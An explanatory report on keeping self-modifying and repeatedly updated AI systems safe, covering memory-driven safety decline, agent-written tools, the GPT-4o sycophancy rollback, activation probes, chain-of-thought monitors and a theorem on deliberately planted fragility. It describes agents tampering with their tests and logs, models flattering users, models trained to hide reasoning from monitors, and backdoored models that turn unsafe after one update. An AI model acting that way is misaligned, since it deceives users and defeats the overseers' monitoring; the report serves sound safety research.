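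Memories of harmless work can also make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that, early in their runs, agents with only benign experiences in memory became more likely to carry out harmful requests. None returned to its original level of safety, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

Another risk is that an agent may reuse a tool in a situation for which it is unsuitable. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a tool, and the second was similar but carried a security risk. Averaged over eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This total comprises 34.5% in which the tool was faulty and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. In another example, an agent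 wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

### Fixed monitors and controls during self-modification

No known experiment has kept a frozen probe or a fixed steering vector in place while a system repeatedly modified itself. The work on frozen probes, such as Duan's, used updates that people had chosen. The nearest study, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026), trained three small models for 500 steps with two self-training methods, one of which was Absolute-Zero. Without protection, the models' refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%.

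To prevent this, Liu and colleagues broke each model's activations into features and identified the 1.2–1.8% that contributed most to refusals. They then changed the training objective to

task score − λ × change in the safety features

where the change is relative to the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network that read the features stayed frozen throughout. Refusals remained above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks as much as they did without the penalty. Penalising unsafe answers with a separate reward model prevented only part of the decline and slowed the improvement.

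The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In its test of different values, refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5, so 0.8 fits the results better. At that setting, the tested model also refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

This constraint applies during training, and the models had no way to switch it off. It does not monitor or control them at run time. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a separate probe would still work on the trained models. The selected features explain only part of the behaviour, since Llama still refused 48.7% of harmful requests when all of them were set to zero.

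The effect on the shop's probe probably depends on what the agent changes. If the agent updates its weights, the results for ordinary fine-tuning are the best guide, and new self-edits could make the probe inaccurate faster than engineers can refit it. If the agent only adds to its memory, the directions inside the model stay the same, but the longer prompts shift the activations, so the alarm threshold may become wrong. If it can edit the code that runs the probe, the probe's accuracy matters less than whether it is still connected. These are inferences, but engineers could easily test them by recording a frozen probe's scores on a fixed set of replies throughout a run such as Shao and colleagues' simulation.

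### Safeguards and the evidence for them

One proposal is to keep the tests where the system can't change them. Agent 114 shows that everything the tests rely on, including the log entries, needs the same protection. An outside auditor can also help. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and cost less than half a cent per case. The more capable GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7%, but it cost about 14 cents per case and raised more false alarms. Sol would still miss about one case in eight, and in a long run later agents could inherit what it missed.

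Another proposal is to approve each change before it takes effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to test new tools in an isolated environment, have a person approve them, and prevent agents in commercial use from changing their own weights. This advice is not an experimental result. A person could review the 80 edits in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but not every note that the shop's agent writes after a conversation. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* calls it an open question whether a system can stay safe over many rounds of change without human input.

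Reviewing a change only at the time of approval can also miss unsafe behavior. In the experiment on tools, nearly half of the unsafe cases involved a sound tool, which a reviewer would have had no reason to reject. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore argues for a check when the system accepts a change and another whenever it uses the result. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) provides some experimental support for this in a study of agents that saved unsafe but successful methods as reusable skills. Safeguards that covered every stage from writing a skill to reusing it stopped these methods from spreading, and one version kept the agents almost as useful as they were without safeguards.

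Rollback, which restores an earlier version, is easy if the system keeps a full record, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does in its archive. But it discards more work the longer a problem goes unnoticed. If engineers discover in round 90 that an edit from round 8 falsified the scores, going back to round 7 discards almost everything, and the scores they used to choose later agents are unreliable too. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that rollback can't undo effects outside the system it restores. The shop can delete the note that linked refunds to high ratings, but it can't easily recover the money. The survey therefore recommends separate limits on spending and permissions, so that an agent can't gain the authority to pay refunds by writing itself a refund tool.

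## Reports from deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI also had to roll back an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Developers' accounts of such events cover conditions that experiments leave out, because real people use the systems, and training, instructions and memory all affect the same model. But a company that makes several changes at once usually can't tell how much each one contributed, and companies choose which failures to describe.

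### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, which scores each answer using several reward signals with different weights. Among other things, the April update changed the use of customer feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

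Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.5 points, and each of two new signals favours the flattering reply by 0.3. The honest reply still leads by 0.2 points with either new signal alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.1 with both. Engineers who checked only which reply was ahead would approve both changes, but they could predict the reversal if they recorded how much each change reduced the lead.

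OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To confirm it, the company would have to train versions with some of the changes left out. Testing every combination of three changes would require eight versions. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small group of users also seemed to like the new model in a trial. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just begun to use as a reward signal in training. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

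By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The two steps resemble input resetting in control engineering, with the prompt as the fast control and the rollback as the slow one. OpenAI writes that the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but it gives no measurements and doesn't say whether it removed the new instructions after the rollback. If they stayed in place, they could have made the older, less flattering model too blunt.

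Users' stored memories may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen them make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. The episode involved retraining, a runtime instruction and memory in one system. In its account, OpenAI mentioned no steering of activations and no experiment that separated their effects.

The public learned this much only because OpenAI published a second, longer account on 2 May. Its first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said mainly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had called the first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the second. OpenAI now promises to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings are good.

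### Instructions that make up for a change in training

OpenAI changed the prompt and then replaced the model. A company could instead keep the updated model and rely on the added instructions. Suppose that after one Sunday's training, the online shop's model more often fails to mention obstacles, such as an order it couldn't find. The engineers add an instruction to report obstacles, and the omissions become rare.

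The weights still have the fault, so the omissions may return if the shop uses the same model in other software or somebody later shortens the prompt. If the engineers test the next version only with the instruction in place, they can't tell whether training has fixed the fault or the instruction is still preventing the omissions. They would have to test with and without the instruction, as they would with a steering vector.

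### Probes for Gemini

Google has deployed activation probes to detect misuse of Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The paper's probes check user prompts for requests that would help with a cyberattack.

The hardest problem was handling longer prompts. Some earlier probes score every token and average the scores. Suppose a harmful request consists of ten consecutive tokens that score 5 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags the prompt. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is −0.94, so the probe misses the request. Kramár and colleagues therefore average over windows of ten tokens and keep the highest result, which here is still 5. Within each window, their probe gives more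 weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important. An attention probe weights tokens in the same way but over the whole prompt.

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

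The first three probes were trained only on short prompts. Two of them would have passed a test on short prompts but missed most attacks in long ones, even though the model's weights were the same. An agent that adds notes to its own memory also makes its prompts longer, so self-modification could cause a probe to miss attacks in the same way without any retraining. This is an inference, because the long prompts in these tests contained computer code, not an agent's notes.

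Kramár and colleagues varied the prompts in these tests but not the version of Gemini, so the results don't show how long a probe keeps working as the model changes. They suggest, however, that refitting a probe takes little compute, since the training set had only 3,175 prompts, and engineers could reuse those prompts with a new model. Training on long prompts as well took 22 times as much compute, which is a good reason to prefer a design that works without them. Probes of the same design also varied in performance by chance, so the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on a separate validation set.

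Someone also has to choose the threshold again. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. With the 50-to-1 ratio used in an earlier version, the design with short windows missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, while false alarms on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%.

A probe combined with a language model gave the best results, with fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A monitor that reads text does not depend on the activations of the model it monitors, so it could help engineers notice that a probe has become stale. But a stale probe may be wrong with high confidence, and then it won't pass the prompt on. Engineers could guard against this by also sending the language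 model a random sample of the prompts that the probe classifies with high confidence.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions. Such a monitor does not need refitting when the monitored model's weights change, because it reads ordinary language. But it can become less useful if the updated model writes down less of its reasoning or learns to control what it writes.

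OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how each stage of training affects a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control its written reasoning. Better pretraining, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, increases the first ability. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

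*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also supports the finding about pretraining. It collects results that show a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. The evidence on later training is less consistent. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that control over written reasoning quickly decreases with more post-training, the stage that includes preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase that control. The effect may depend on the model and the kind of training, so a company can't assume that its monitor will be as useful after an update as before.

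Further training may also be able to restore the readability of reasoning that earlier training has damaged. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For example, if reading the reasoning doubles the probability a reader would give to the actual answer, the reasoning has supplied one bit of information. The method uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It was tested on research models, not products. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that had become less readable, including one that earlier training had taught to hide its reasoning from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

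Anthropic is putting more effort into monitors that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors. These monitors can detect reasoning that the model never writes down, but ordinary fine-tuning can make them stale, as it did with many of Duan's probes.

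### Why tests before an update cannot vouch for the model after it

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee that the model will stay safe after a small, harmless update.

A toy model shows why. It calculates the refund for a customer who is owed x euros by multiplying x by two weights, a and b:

refund = b·a·x

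In version A, both weights are 1. In version B, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both versions refund exactly what the shop owes for every x, so comparing their refunds cannot distinguish them. An engineer trains each version for one step on one example, in which a customer who is owed €1 receives €1.10. With the loss ½(refund − target)² and a step size of 0.1, each weight grows by 0.01 times the other weight.

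| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before training | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Refund per euro owed | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| Weights after one step | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Refund per euro owed | €1.02 | €2.00 |

Version B now pays out twice what the shop owes, although the example specified only 10% more. Before training, the outputs depended only on the product of the weights, but the effect of training depended on each weight separately.

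The proof does the same with matrices. If part of a network computes W₂W₁x, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ does not change the output, because A⁻¹A cancels. Bakman and colleagues choose A so that one training step on a given dataset makes the network give a particular forbidden answer.

A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the answers on a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs. It is robust to a dataset if this remains true after one step of gradient descent on that dataset, whatever the step size. According to the theorem, for any non-empty list and dataset, static alignment does not imply robustness, and even unlimited questioning cannot certify it. The theorem assumes that a statically aligned network exists, that the network has more hidden units than it needs, and that some mild technical conditions hold. The tester may see only inputs and outputs, and whoever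 builds the network is free to choose A.

The theorem proves that a fragile twin of a well-behaved model can exist. It does not show that a particular model is fragile or that ordinary training produces such models. The definition of robustness is also so strict that even an unremarkable model can fail it if the step is large enough. Version A, for example, would also pay double with a step size of about 4.1. It is more worrying that two models with identical outputs can behave so differently after the same small step.

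To see whether real language models could have this fault, Bakman and colleagues built it into Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained the weights θ to minimise

L(θ; safe answers) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; ordinary data); unsafe answers)

where L is the usual training loss and η is the step size. The first term keeps the current model safe. The second makes the model unsafe after one step on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that a safety classifier judged safe. Each update was a single step.

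| Data for the update | Llama, original | Llama, fragile | Mistral, original | Mistral, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| Same Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly (other instructions) | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. The fault also appeared with data the researchers had not used to create it, though hardly at all with mathematics problems. Similar training produced models that became dishonest or revealed private information after one step. But the researchers could not create a model that was safe before the update and unsafe after it when they reduced the step size to 0.00001.

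In another experiment, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama to produce random sequences only after an update. As they raised the rank of the LoRA matrices from 2 to 16, which increased the number of adjustable weights, the number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion to the rank.

Unlike the networks in the proof, these fragile models did not exactly match the originals' outputs, so a wide enough set of tests might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that somebody who knows the tests can add them to the training data. They leave open whether such faults arise without deliberate training. The original models hardly changed after one step, which is some reassurance that the faults don't arise by accident. But a supplier could still hide a fault on purpose, and the shop would have to rely on the supplier if it fine-tuned a model it hadn't trained itself.

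### Testing again after each update

Testing is still useful despite the theorem. Bakman and colleagues point out that a tester can check whether the current model gives any of a finite list of forbidden answers. Testing the updated model before release would have exposed the fragile models in their experiment. A test result applies only to the version tested, so the shop would have to repeat the tests every Sunday.

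If the shop's engineers examine 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no flattery, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce this result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even this holds only if the conversations resemble those that customers will have and the engineers can recognise flattery. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-4o before release, but its tests did not measure the behaviour that had changed.

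Besides questioning the model, engineers with access to the weights can copy it, train each copy briefly on different harmless data and test the copies. This would reveal a fault that a small update could trigger, if the trial updates resembled the real ones. The results with mathematics problems show that one kind of trial data is not enough.

Some companies have made parts of this work routine. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. This matters when staff and automated agents use a model before the public does. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the scoring code and most of the datasets OpenAI uses to test whether written reasoning can be monitored, so other developers can run the same tests on successive versions of their models.

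Automation can also make it easier to repeat attacks on a safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways around the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's bug bounties pay outsiders to find such weaknesses, and its goal was to match or exceed what all the participants could find together. It reported in October 2026 that it had met this goal. A company could run a system like this after every update, whereas a bug bounty can take months.

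Automated tests could run in the five hours between Cursor's releases, but they are harder to fit into a system that changes itself after every conversation, because the next customer may arrive before the tests finish. The shop could keep the agent's new notes and tools in a separate copy, test that copy overnight and let customers use it only if it passes. Customers would then never use an untested version, but the agent's changes would reach them a day late.
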